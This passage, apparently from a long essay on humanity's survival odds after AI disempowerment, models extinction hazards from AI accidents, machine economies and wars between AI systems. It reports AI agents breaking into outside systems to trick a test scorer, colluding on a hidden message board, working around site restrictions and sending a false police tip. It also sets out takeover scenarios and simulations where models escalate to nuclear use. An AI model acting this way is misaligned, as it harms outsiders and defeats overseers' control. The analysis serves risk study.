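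In November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government team in north-eastern Brazil. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to La Nación's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns*. Funai activated a contingency plan to limit the health risks and said it still did not seek contact, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Nobody yet knows why the Awá came, but campaigners suspect that loggers and other intruders had strained their food supply.

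Isolated groups are an imperfect comparison for a disempowered humanity. They often number in the dozens or hundreds, so one epidemic can destroy a whole people, while the same disease would barely change the world's population. They are also in danger because other humans carry germs that are new to them. AI systems don't carry human diseases, so humanity as a whole would face an equivalent danger only from a new germ from a laboratory, an animal or a long-separated human population.

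In other ways, isolated peoples are better off than a disempowered humanity might be. They can feed themselves without outside help. The outsiders who hold power over them are also human, and many care about these peoples' welfare. Outsiders also have reason to contain outbreaks for their own safety, because doctors can catch the diseases they treat and a neglected epidemic in the forest may soon spread to cities. AI systems would not have this reason because they cannot catch human diseases.

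## AI accidents and damage to the human environment

AI systems could also kill people by accident, through sudden failure or slow damage. In a sudden failure, the machines that supply food, water, power or medicine stop working, and people have nothing to replace them with. In slow damage, the machines work properly, but their ordinary activity uses up or poisons things that people need and machines don't. People would notice a sudden failure within days, while slow damage could build up for generations.

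### When the machines stop

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways many services can fail together. In a common-mode failure, the services share a weakness, such as the same faulty software. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. A spare generator protects the pumps from a power cut, but spare farms are no help if they run the same faulty software as the main ones.

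*The Economics of p(doom)* considers an extreme case in which the AI system that runs the whole economy permanently stops working. For example, it might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing its job. People couldn't operate or repair the factories and computers left behind, and might have to go back to much more primitive technology. The paper leaves open whether they would survive.

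That would depend largely on how long the failure lasted and how much food people had stored. Suppose that food production fails worldwide once a century on average and that repairs take a week on average, with long repairs exponentially less likely than short ones. Suppose also that everyone dies if the food runs out before repairs are finished, which is pessimistic because some people could fish or farm.

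| Food stores | Chance that a failure outlasts them | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1 in 148 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 10^29 |
| 10 weeks | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 64% |
| 20 weeks | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 49 billion | 99.998% |

A few months of stored food protects people well in this example only because every failure is eventually repaired. If one failure in a thousand were permanent, the hazard rate would be at least 1 in 100,000 per year however much food people stored, and their chance of surviving a million years would be at most 0.0045%. They could improve those odds only by learning to feed themselves before the stores ran out.

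AI systems need electricity too, so they would have their own reason to fix a power failure. But they could keep running for centuries without repairing farms or drug factories.

### The Production Web

The best-known account of slow damage is a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In the first, software that helps managers run their companies turns out to do most of the managers' work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they can negotiate faster than people. Robotic factories that can build almost anything join them, and together they form a "production web" that can run without outside help. Most of the companies replace all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

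Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its own industry, but its true goal is whatever its software learned in training, which nobody can read directly. Meanwhile, people have plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need for an audit. The courts can't help much either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who seem to be better off.

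By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, the companies have well-defended facilities and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out until people can't survive.

Critch retells the story with some details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By then, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

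All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives each of them, no matter who takes the individual steps. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one company safe, or closing it, would probably not change where the economy was heading.

### The Flash Economy

A faster version, the "flash economy", takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to set up organisations that make deals without human staff. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Some officials worry, but governments coordinate more slowly than they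 would in a pandemic because the organisations appear to be doing good.

Early in the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting one another. People realise the danger too late, and the same resources run out as in the slower stories.

Each factory in this story produces five more per day until it exhausts its resources. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, so shortages of materials or energy would have to slow the expansion almost immediately. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen. Even a much slower expansion could be too fast for governments that take years to negotiate a treaty.

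### A world without farms

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a more political route to the same result. Humanoid robots become common, and many people come to think of them as friends. Some countries give them legal rights and later let them run for office. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons, and soon they are the main producers and consumers, and most of the voters. Politicians and businesses no longer have much reason to care what people want.

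In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and robots kill those who turn to violence. After farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining people die within a few years from starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

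The scenario stops slightly short of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and if "most of the remaining people" died, a few thousand could survive on land that machines didn't use. They deliberately exclude falling birth rates, which could end humanity without killing anyone.

### Where could people stop it?

People could interrupt these stories at several points, but they have fewer options as the stories go on.

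| Stage | What could stop it | Who could still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes over management | Shared limits on automation, or refusal by owners and customers | People, while companies need their work and money |
| Automated companies trade mainly with one another | Audits, taxes, control of land and currency | Governments that act together |
| People depend on those companies for basic needs | Independent farms, water supplies and food stores | Governments and local communities |
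| Companies no longer need people | Force | Probably no human group |
| Farmland and clean water disappear | Limits on industry, or restoration | AI systems |

The early stages are the easiest to dispute. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that nearly all the stories depend on businesses adopting whatever is most efficient, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The commenter still considered the post one of the most important on the subject and expected that more detailed stories could answer most of these objections.

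Delay would help only if people used the time to find a lasting solution. If resistance to full automation had a 10% chance of collapsing each decade, it would have about a 65% chance of collapsing within a century. A permanently disempowered population would have lost the chance to regulate or tax companies. It might still own farms and wells, but it couldn't stop anyone from taking them.

Extinction, the final stage, is less certain than the stories suggest. Farmland would disappear one place at a time, so people in remote areas might survive long after everyone else had starved. Losing the oxygen in the air would leave no refuge, but it would be extremely hard to bring about. Burning fuel at today's rate would take tens of thousands of years to use it up, and the fuel would run out long before then. Loss of land and widespread poisoning seem much more plausible ways for ordinary industry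 to kill people, though either would have to reach almost everywhere to cause extinction.

### A deadline instead of a yearly risk

The danger from losing farmland would build up over time, rather than arrive at random like an asteroid. If machines occupy 1% of the world's farmland and their share grows by 5% a year, they will have all of it in 94 years. At 30% a year, they will have it in 18. The hazard rate could stay close to zero for most of either period and then rise sharply.

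*The Economics of p(doom)* has a simple model of such a deadline. An AI system tries to maximise human consumption, but its measure of consumption leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, a particular nutrient or a survivable temperature. Providing this essential thing uses resources without raising measured consumption, so the system provides as little as possible. At first, it may be unable to produce what it measures without also providing the essential thing. If a new technology later removes that constraint, the system stops providing it and people die. Their chance of survival is 100% until that date and zero afterwards.

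For instance, machines might keep rivers clean because dirty water damages their cooling systems. People downstream could drink safely for centuries, until someone invented a cooling system that worked just as well with poisoned water.

A hidden deadline limits what people could learn from a long period of safety. If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, each safe year is evidence that it is low. With a hidden deadline, extinction could come in the decade after a thousand safe years, and the survival record would contain no sign of it.

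### Mounting risk

The same paper's model of a rising hazard rate is meant to capture side effects of growth, such as pollution and a growing risk of catastrophic war. It assumes that AI systems do nothing to reduce this risk. The formula for the logarithmic version is

*h*(*t*) = ε ln *C*(*t*).

Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to live, and ε sets how dangerous growth is. If consumption starts at that minimum and grows exponentially at rate *g*, then ln *C*(*t*) = *gt*. The hazard rate is then ε*gt*, and adding it up over time gives

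*S*(*t*) = e^(−ε*gt*²/2).

The average time to extinction is √(π/(2ε*g*)). Because time is squared in the formula for survival, a period ten times as long has a hundred times the cumulative hazard. In the next table, ε is one in a million.

| Growth per year | Hazard rate after a century | Average time to extinction | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
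| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 5,600 years | 98% | 8% |
| 30% | 1 in 33,000 | 2,300 years | 86% | 0.00003% |

But growth at these rates couldn't last that long. At 30% a year, consumption would multiply by 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 600 years. At 5% it would take about 3,700 years. Some consumption uses very little matter, but it is hard to see how it could grow by that much.

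The hazard rate would stop rising once growth stopped. If consumption levelled off at a billion times the minimum, the rate would settle at about 1 in 48,000 per year. People would then have roughly a 13% chance of surviving 100,000 years and a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving a million.

The other version has an upper limit built in:

*h*(*t*) = *h*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−ζ(*C*(*t*) − 1))).

ζ sets how quickly the rate approaches its limit, *h*ₘₐₓ. With the paper's value of 0.00005 and 30% growth from the minimum, the rate reaches 95% of its limit in about 37 years and is almost constant after that. In one example, *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a deliberately tiny limit of 1 in a million per year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years and a 0.0045% chance of lasting 10 million.

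A limit can therefore give humanity much more time. By the paper's calculation, a planner who cared about human welfare would accept a limit of up to about 1 in 11,400 per year in exchange for 30% growth, assuming a fairly cautious attitude to risk and a 3% yearly discount on future welfare. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 0.02% chance of lasting 100,000 years. A risk that looks acceptable in an economic calculation may still be far too high for long-term survival, because the discount gives the distant future almost no weight.

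No data support any particular value of ε or *h*ₘₐₓ. The paper suggests that AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to "mere decades", but this is a judgement that the formulas don't establish. In the logarithmic version with 30% growth, an expected lifespan of 50 years would require the hazard rate to reach about 3% per year by the fiftieth year.

The assumption that AI systems do nothing about the risk matters more than the exact formula. According to the paper, a well-meaning system would probably reduce the risk if it is "corrigible", which here means that it can correct its goals as new harms come to light. A system whose goals became fixed before anyone discovered a harm might keep causing it. Even if people discovered the harm after losing control, they could not change the system's goals.

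### Accidents so far

AI systems have already caused unintended harm to outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the AI company OpenAI was testing them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

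According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also misused a service hosted by a third company, Modal, which told Axios that its own platform was not compromised (*Scoop*, 2026).

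Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has reported similar problems. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. In October, the company disclosed further unintended actions on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. It said these had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

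Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the October cases as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police system marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

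None of these incidents came close to causing extinction, and they don't provide a long-run hazard rate. They occurred over a few months, mostly in tests, and involved models that companies will soon replace. Nobody knows how often a small accident of this kind would grow into a large one. By the looser standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to natural risks, even three years of widespread AI use without extinction would rule out only yearly extinction risks above about 54%.

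The incidents show that AI systems can harm outsiders while pursuing an unrelated task, and that people may be slow to notice. The response also relies heavily on human authority. Disempowered people could not cut off live internet access for all of a company's internal evaluations, as Anthropic did, or tell AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents, as the US government did.

### Would better systems have fewer accidents?

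More capable systems might make fewer mistakes. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Systems with better judgement might not have attacked Hugging Face. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports, gives some evidence of improvement. The newer model Claude Mythos Preview failed a test of reckless actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

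Despite its good test score, Mythos Preview was involved in one of the October incidents, in which it exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, Search Engine Journal reports. Even with a failure rate about 31 times lower, AI systems would cause more accidents if they took 100 times as many actions, and each accident could be worse if they controlled more of the world.

Capable systems could also repair damage that people can't. They might clean up a poisoned river, breed crops for ruined soil or restart a failed food supply before anyone starved. *The Economics of p(doom)* says that AI could lower other risks, for example by designing vaccines or helping people settle other planets, but could also raise them by designing deadly pathogens.

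But AI systems that are good at repairs may have no reason to make the ones people need. If a chemical leak corroded power lines and poisoned wells, AI systems would probably fix the power lines and stop any further leaks that threatened them. They would clean the wells only if they cared about people, still needed them, or had goals that included clean drinking water. Better engineering would make the cleanup easier, so even slight concern for people might be enough, but systems with no such concern could leave the wells poisoned indefinitely.

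## Conflicts among AI systems

Wars have always killed people who took no part in them. If AI systems held all the military power and fought one another, every human would be a bystander. The fighting could destroy the farms, power stations and waterworks that people depend on, or one side could use a weapon whose effects spread across the planet. If one side valued people, its rivals might also take them hostage, or kill them as they would destroy any other enemy asset.

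Critch and Tsimerman describe how such a war might start. Robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Armies hand control of millions of drones to AI systems and program them with "red lines" that trigger an automatic attack. Leaders tighten the red lines to look tough. A small violation then sets off a counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the fighting spreads. The machines keep fighting even as the people of their own countries die, until almost nobody is left.

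Human armies stop fighting when they run out of soldiers or the will to continue, but an automated army could keep fighting as long as it had factories and energy, even long after the war had become hopeless for anyone living nearby.

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with its private vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die. Hostages have some protection because they are usually worth more alive than dead, but a threat to kill them works only if the other side believes it.

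### Frequency and lethality

The hazard rate from war is the average number of major conflicts per year, *w*, times the chance that any one of them kills everyone, *k*:

*h* = *w* × *k*.

Suppose AI systems fight a major war once every thousand years on average. To keep the risk of human extinction from these wars below 1 in 10 million per year, each war must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The table gives humanity's chance of surviving a million years of such wars.

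| Average time between wars | *k* = 1 in 100 | *k* = 1 in 1,000 | *k* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4 in 10^44 | 0.0045% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0045% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 90% | 99% |

*k* is an average over wars of every size, so rare, very large wars can account for most of it. If one war in 100 has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the other 99 pose no threat to humanity, *k* is 1 in 1,000. That is ten times too high if wars happen once every thousand years.

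A record of wars that humans survived would be weak evidence that *k* was low enough. By the looser standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for natural risks, ten such wars would rule out only values above about 21%. Ruling out values above 1 in 10,000 would take about 23,000 wars, and the weapons would surely change over that many wars.

The frequency of these conflicts is just as uncertain. *The puzzle of war*, a forum post on why wars happen, gives two reasons why large wars between states have become rarer: people value life more than they used to, and nuclear weapons deter attacks. AI systems might not value human life at all, and deterrence works on them only if they could lose something they can't easily replace.

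### Would anyone survive the worst weapons?

Some people would probably survive even if all of today's nuclear weapons were used. Vermeer's team at RAND considered an AI system that could launch all of the world's warheads, about 12,000. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the system targeted the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

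This is reassuring about a single war, but "probably" is a much weaker claim than "9,999 times in 10,000". Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war works out to 1 in 100,000 per year, which is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10 million, although his estimate includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The finding also depends on the size and type of today's arsenals. An automated economy could build far more warheads, or weapons that don't have to strike cities one by one. One possible example, from Vermeer's article, is industrial greenhouse gases. Some are so much more potent than carbon dioxide that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make all of Earth too hot for people to live. They would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. AI systems at war might release them deliberately if their machines could tolerate more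 heat than people can.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares a standoff between AI systems to the Cold War. If the systems handled it badly, the result would be nuclear war at best, and could be far worse if weapons had advanced by then.

### Why fight at all?

Very capable AI systems would have a reason to avoid war with each other, because war destroys things that both sides want. Both would do better to predict the result and divide what they are fighting over accordingly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that rational opponents almost always have some bargain that both would prefer to fighting, and it treats the fact that wars still happen as the central puzzle about war.

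Suppose systems A and B want the same territory. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the territory's value. If neither side minds taking risks, war is worth 50% of the territory to A and 30% to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than war. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the two sides' losses from fighting, as fractions of the territory's value, are *c*_A and *c*_B, both sides do better with a peaceful split that gives A between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

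The costs in this formula are the costs to A and B, so human deaths don't count unless A or B cares about them. Clifton similarly notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict harmful to people might not be harmful to the AI systems fighting it. Systems with backups of themselves and cheap, replaceable robots might lose very little in a war that killed every human.

Wars are also harder to avoid when they cost little. If fighting costs each side only 1% of the territory's value, A's share must lie between 59% and 61%. If A thinks its chance of winning is 65% while B thinks A's chance is 60%, A will insist on at least 64% and B will concede no more than 61%, so they fight. With costs of 10%, the same disagreement would leave a wide range of deals that both sides would accept.

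Fearon identifies three things that could stop rational opponents from reaching a bargain: private information, an inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

### Private information

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing that its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Revealing its war plan might have convinced Russia, but would have made the plan less likely to work.

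AI systems might have a way around this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that an AI system, unlike a person, could credibly commit to erasing private information. Two rivals could therefore let an AI inspector examine their weapons and plans, report the likely winner and erase everything else it had learned. They could also run a simulated war and accept the result.

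But each side would still gain by hiding weapons from the inspector. Hammond and colleagues warn that bargaining fails for strategic reasons rather than from a lack of ability, so smarter systems may not fix the problem. AI systems may also be harder to assess than armies. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that people and AI systems would struggle to bargain because the systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Two AI systems with very different designs might have the same trouble with each other.

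### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sometimes each side knows exactly how strong the other is, but neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to.

A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% of the time if B did, and war costs each side 10% of the prize. A won't accept a peaceful split that gives it less than 65% of the prize. B would win 55% of the time by attacking first, so it won't accept less than 45%. Together they need 110%, so no peaceful split can satisfy both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that first-strike advantages more often make other causes of war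 worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

An AI system might be able to disable a rival with a fast cyberattack before the rival could respond. But software can keep copies of itself in thousands of places, so a surprise attack might fail to eliminate the rival, leaving little reason to try one.

Shifts in power may be more dangerous. Suppose A has a 50% chance of beating B this year and will have a 70% chance from next year on. The disputed resources are worth 1 unit per year, each year counts 5% less than the one before, and war would reduce B's payoff by 2 units.

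- If B attacks now, it has an even chance of holding the resources forever. That is worth 10 units on average, or 8 after the cost of the war.
- If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most all of this year's resources, worth 1 unit. From next year A can demand 80%, because B will then be too weak to do better by fighting. B's remaining 20% is worth 3.8 units, for a total of 4.8.

B therefore attacks. An equal split every year would be worth 10 units to each side, which both would prefer to war, but A would gain by breaking the agreement as soon as it was stronger. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

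δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

AI could make such shifts larger and faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries racing to build advanced AI and considers commitment problems the greater danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. It finds that reassurance would be difficult if the rivals were very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it, but that promises could work well if they were unsure.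 If so, AI systems that forecast one another's growth accurately would lack the uncertainty that still helps human governments keep the peace.

### Can AI systems bind themselves?

AI systems might be able to make their promises credible in a way that people can't. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI system might rewrite its own goals to become a better partner. If its rivals could inspect the new goals, they would know that its goals favored keeping its promises.

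Some evidence suggests that AI models cooperate when they can make binding deals. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that reward selfish play. In one game, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. All the models cheated when they played once without a way to make a deal. They cooperated far more when they could sign contracts that moved points between players, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan both players knew. For example, if a contract moves 2 points from a cheat to the other player, a lone cheat ends up with 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points it would get by cooperating.

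Repeating the game helped much less when the players kept changing partners. The study's main limitation for this question is that the experimenters' software enforced every contract. Armed AI systems would have no such enforcer unless they built one or could verifiably bind themselves.

The same tools also make threats more believable. Miller and colleagues list threats and blackmail among the reasons an AI system might change its goals. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each commit in advance to a minimum demand. If one commits to demanding at least 50% of a resource and the other at least 70%, they can no longer agree, and they may have already committed to fighting if there is no deal. The systems can make their commitments conditional to avoid this, but each also has a reason to commit early to pressure the other.

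Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", as a historical example of a rigid commitment. The Soviet Union built this automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. This made retaliation more credible but left little chance of correcting a mistake. Human supervisors may also fail to correct one. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it.

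### Stakes that won't divide

Some prizes are hard to share, such as a throne or control over the design of the next generation of AI systems. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because opponents can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in compensation. AI systems could do the same, but whoever lost the draw would have to accept the result, so this solution also depends on whether they can keep their promises.

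Some AI systems could still have goals that make compromise impossible. A system that wanted its rival gone would count the rival's survival against any peace deal, and a system that valued fighting for its own sake would have no reason to seek a bargain.

### Experiments with current models

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when they started from a neutral scenario and had peaceful options.

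In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between three newer models, each playing the leader of a nuclear superpower. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

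| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when the program raised the already extreme actions it had chosen to the maximum. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only 25% of the time.

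GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance of power shifted, as Fearon's theory of preventive war predicts.

These games probably exaggerate the danger. Every game had a winner, so the models had something to gain from escalating and nothing real to lose. They were also playing the roles of human leaders in scenarios that resemble the Cold War, rather than protecting their own interests.

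*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with a much larger sample. The researchers asked eight models to advise countries in 151 invented scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, at 1.9%, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

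If a system had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use in each of fifty such crises, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be about 62%. The models were also inconsistent, which would make it difficult for a rival to predict what such a system would do. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

Conflict can also do harm without weapons. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Groups using the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. If AI systems competed like this over real land and water, people could lose both.

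These models are all out of date, and none of the experiments can provide a value for *w*. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that AI systems would avoid conflict simply because they are intelligent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can also cooperate very well, at least when they are alike. One possible reason, according to Hammond and colleagues, is that a system facing a near-copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice, and so decide that it is better off cooperating. Rivals with different designs and goals would have less reason to expect this of each other.

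### Many powers or one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether a single superintelligent AI system or several would shape the future. The number matters because it affects how many pairs of systems could fight. Ten rivals form 45 pairs. If each pair fought a major war once every 45,000 years on average, there would be a war somewhere about every thousand years. With only two rivals, there would be one every 45,000 years. (Alliances could change these numbers in either direction, by deterring attacks or by drawing more systems into each war.)

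A single dominant system would have no rivals left to fight, and competition could no longer push it to neglect people. But people would then depend entirely on that system. If it had no use for them, or a fault stopped it from looking after them, no other power could help them.

Whether one AI system or several rival systems would be safer depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose a single system has a 50% chance of letting everyone die soon after it takes control, and otherwise keeps the total extinction risk at 1 in 10 million per year. Suppose rival systems would instead fight a war every thousand years, each with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, and people would face no other extinction risk.

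| Time span | Chance of survival under one system | Chance of survival under rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 50% | 90% |
| 100,000 years | 50% | 37% |
| 1 million years | 45% | 0.0045% |

With these invented numbers, the rivals are safer for about the first 70,000 years and the single system is safer after that. Someone who cared only about people alive today would therefore choose the rivals, but the single system would give humanity a better chance of lasting a million years.

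The comparison leaves out how one system would come to dominate. If it had to defeat its rivals, people would first have to survive that war. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a global war that leaves a small group of AI systems in charge. People who survive live pleasantly under these systems for a time, but once the economy can run without them, the systems harvest them and the rest of the living world for raw materials.

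A lasting settlement among several powers might prevent war without putting one of them in charge. It would have to break down very rarely or do very little harm when it did. If it broke down once every 10,000 years and each breakdown led to a war with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the hazard rate would be 1 in 10 million per year. The settlement would also need to be enforced. An enforcer strong enough to control every other AI system would itself be a dominant power, and people would depend on it in much the same way. Alternatively, the systems could bind themselves, perhaps by building the agreement into their own goals and those of their successors. Such an agreement would keep people safe from war even if it never mentioned them, but they would have no claim to food, land or protection unless one of the parties had asked for that to be included.

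## Whether AI systems would protect people, and for how long

People would not have to reduce their own risks if AI systems did it for them. This is the best reply to the argument from cumulative risk because it rejects only the fourth premise, that nobody else will reliably reduce hazards on people's behalf. Asteroids, diseases and wars among machines could all remain dangerous, and people could be helpless against them, but humanity would still survive if AI systems kept the danger low enough.

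The reply works only if AI systems have some reason to devote resources to protecting people, and only if they keep doing so for a very long time. Most of the debate so far is about whether they would start protecting people.

### A little care might be enough

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that humanity will probably survive and live well, but with only a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of getting more. Advanced AI systems would have ample skill and technology, so keeping people safe would use up only matter, energy and computing power, and people need very little of these. Nesov estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and humanity could live comfortably around one star in one of them.

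AI systems would need to care only a little about people to protect them, because doing so would take few resources. Nesov suggests that people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. AI systems could pick up a similar attitude from the human writing they learn from, or from alignment work that only partly succeeds.

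Advanced AI systems would also have no reason to exploit people, because they would have no use for them. Factory farms, by contrast, treat animals badly because the animals are profitable. Nesov sees this uselessness as partly a safeguard, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as the main danger, since companies and governments would lose their current reason to serve people.

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction in a takeover rests on similar reasoning about the resources needed to keep people alive. Keeping people alive would mainly delay AI systems, which would have to slow their industrial expansion while they moved people into shelters. Greenblatt expects this delay to last less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Some galaxies move out of reach during any delay because the universe is expanding, but AI systems would probably lose well under a billionth of the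 resources they could ever use. Leaving the Earth undamaged would use more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might use a trillionth.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save people. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also estimates perhaps a 30% chance of a strong motive, meaning that AI systems would give up more than a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive.

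### Would slight care buy anything?

Caring slightly about something doesn't always lead to spending anything on it. Suppose an AI system divides its resources between its own projects, *x*, and people, *y*, and gives people a very small weight, *w*. One possible goal is to maximise

(1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*.

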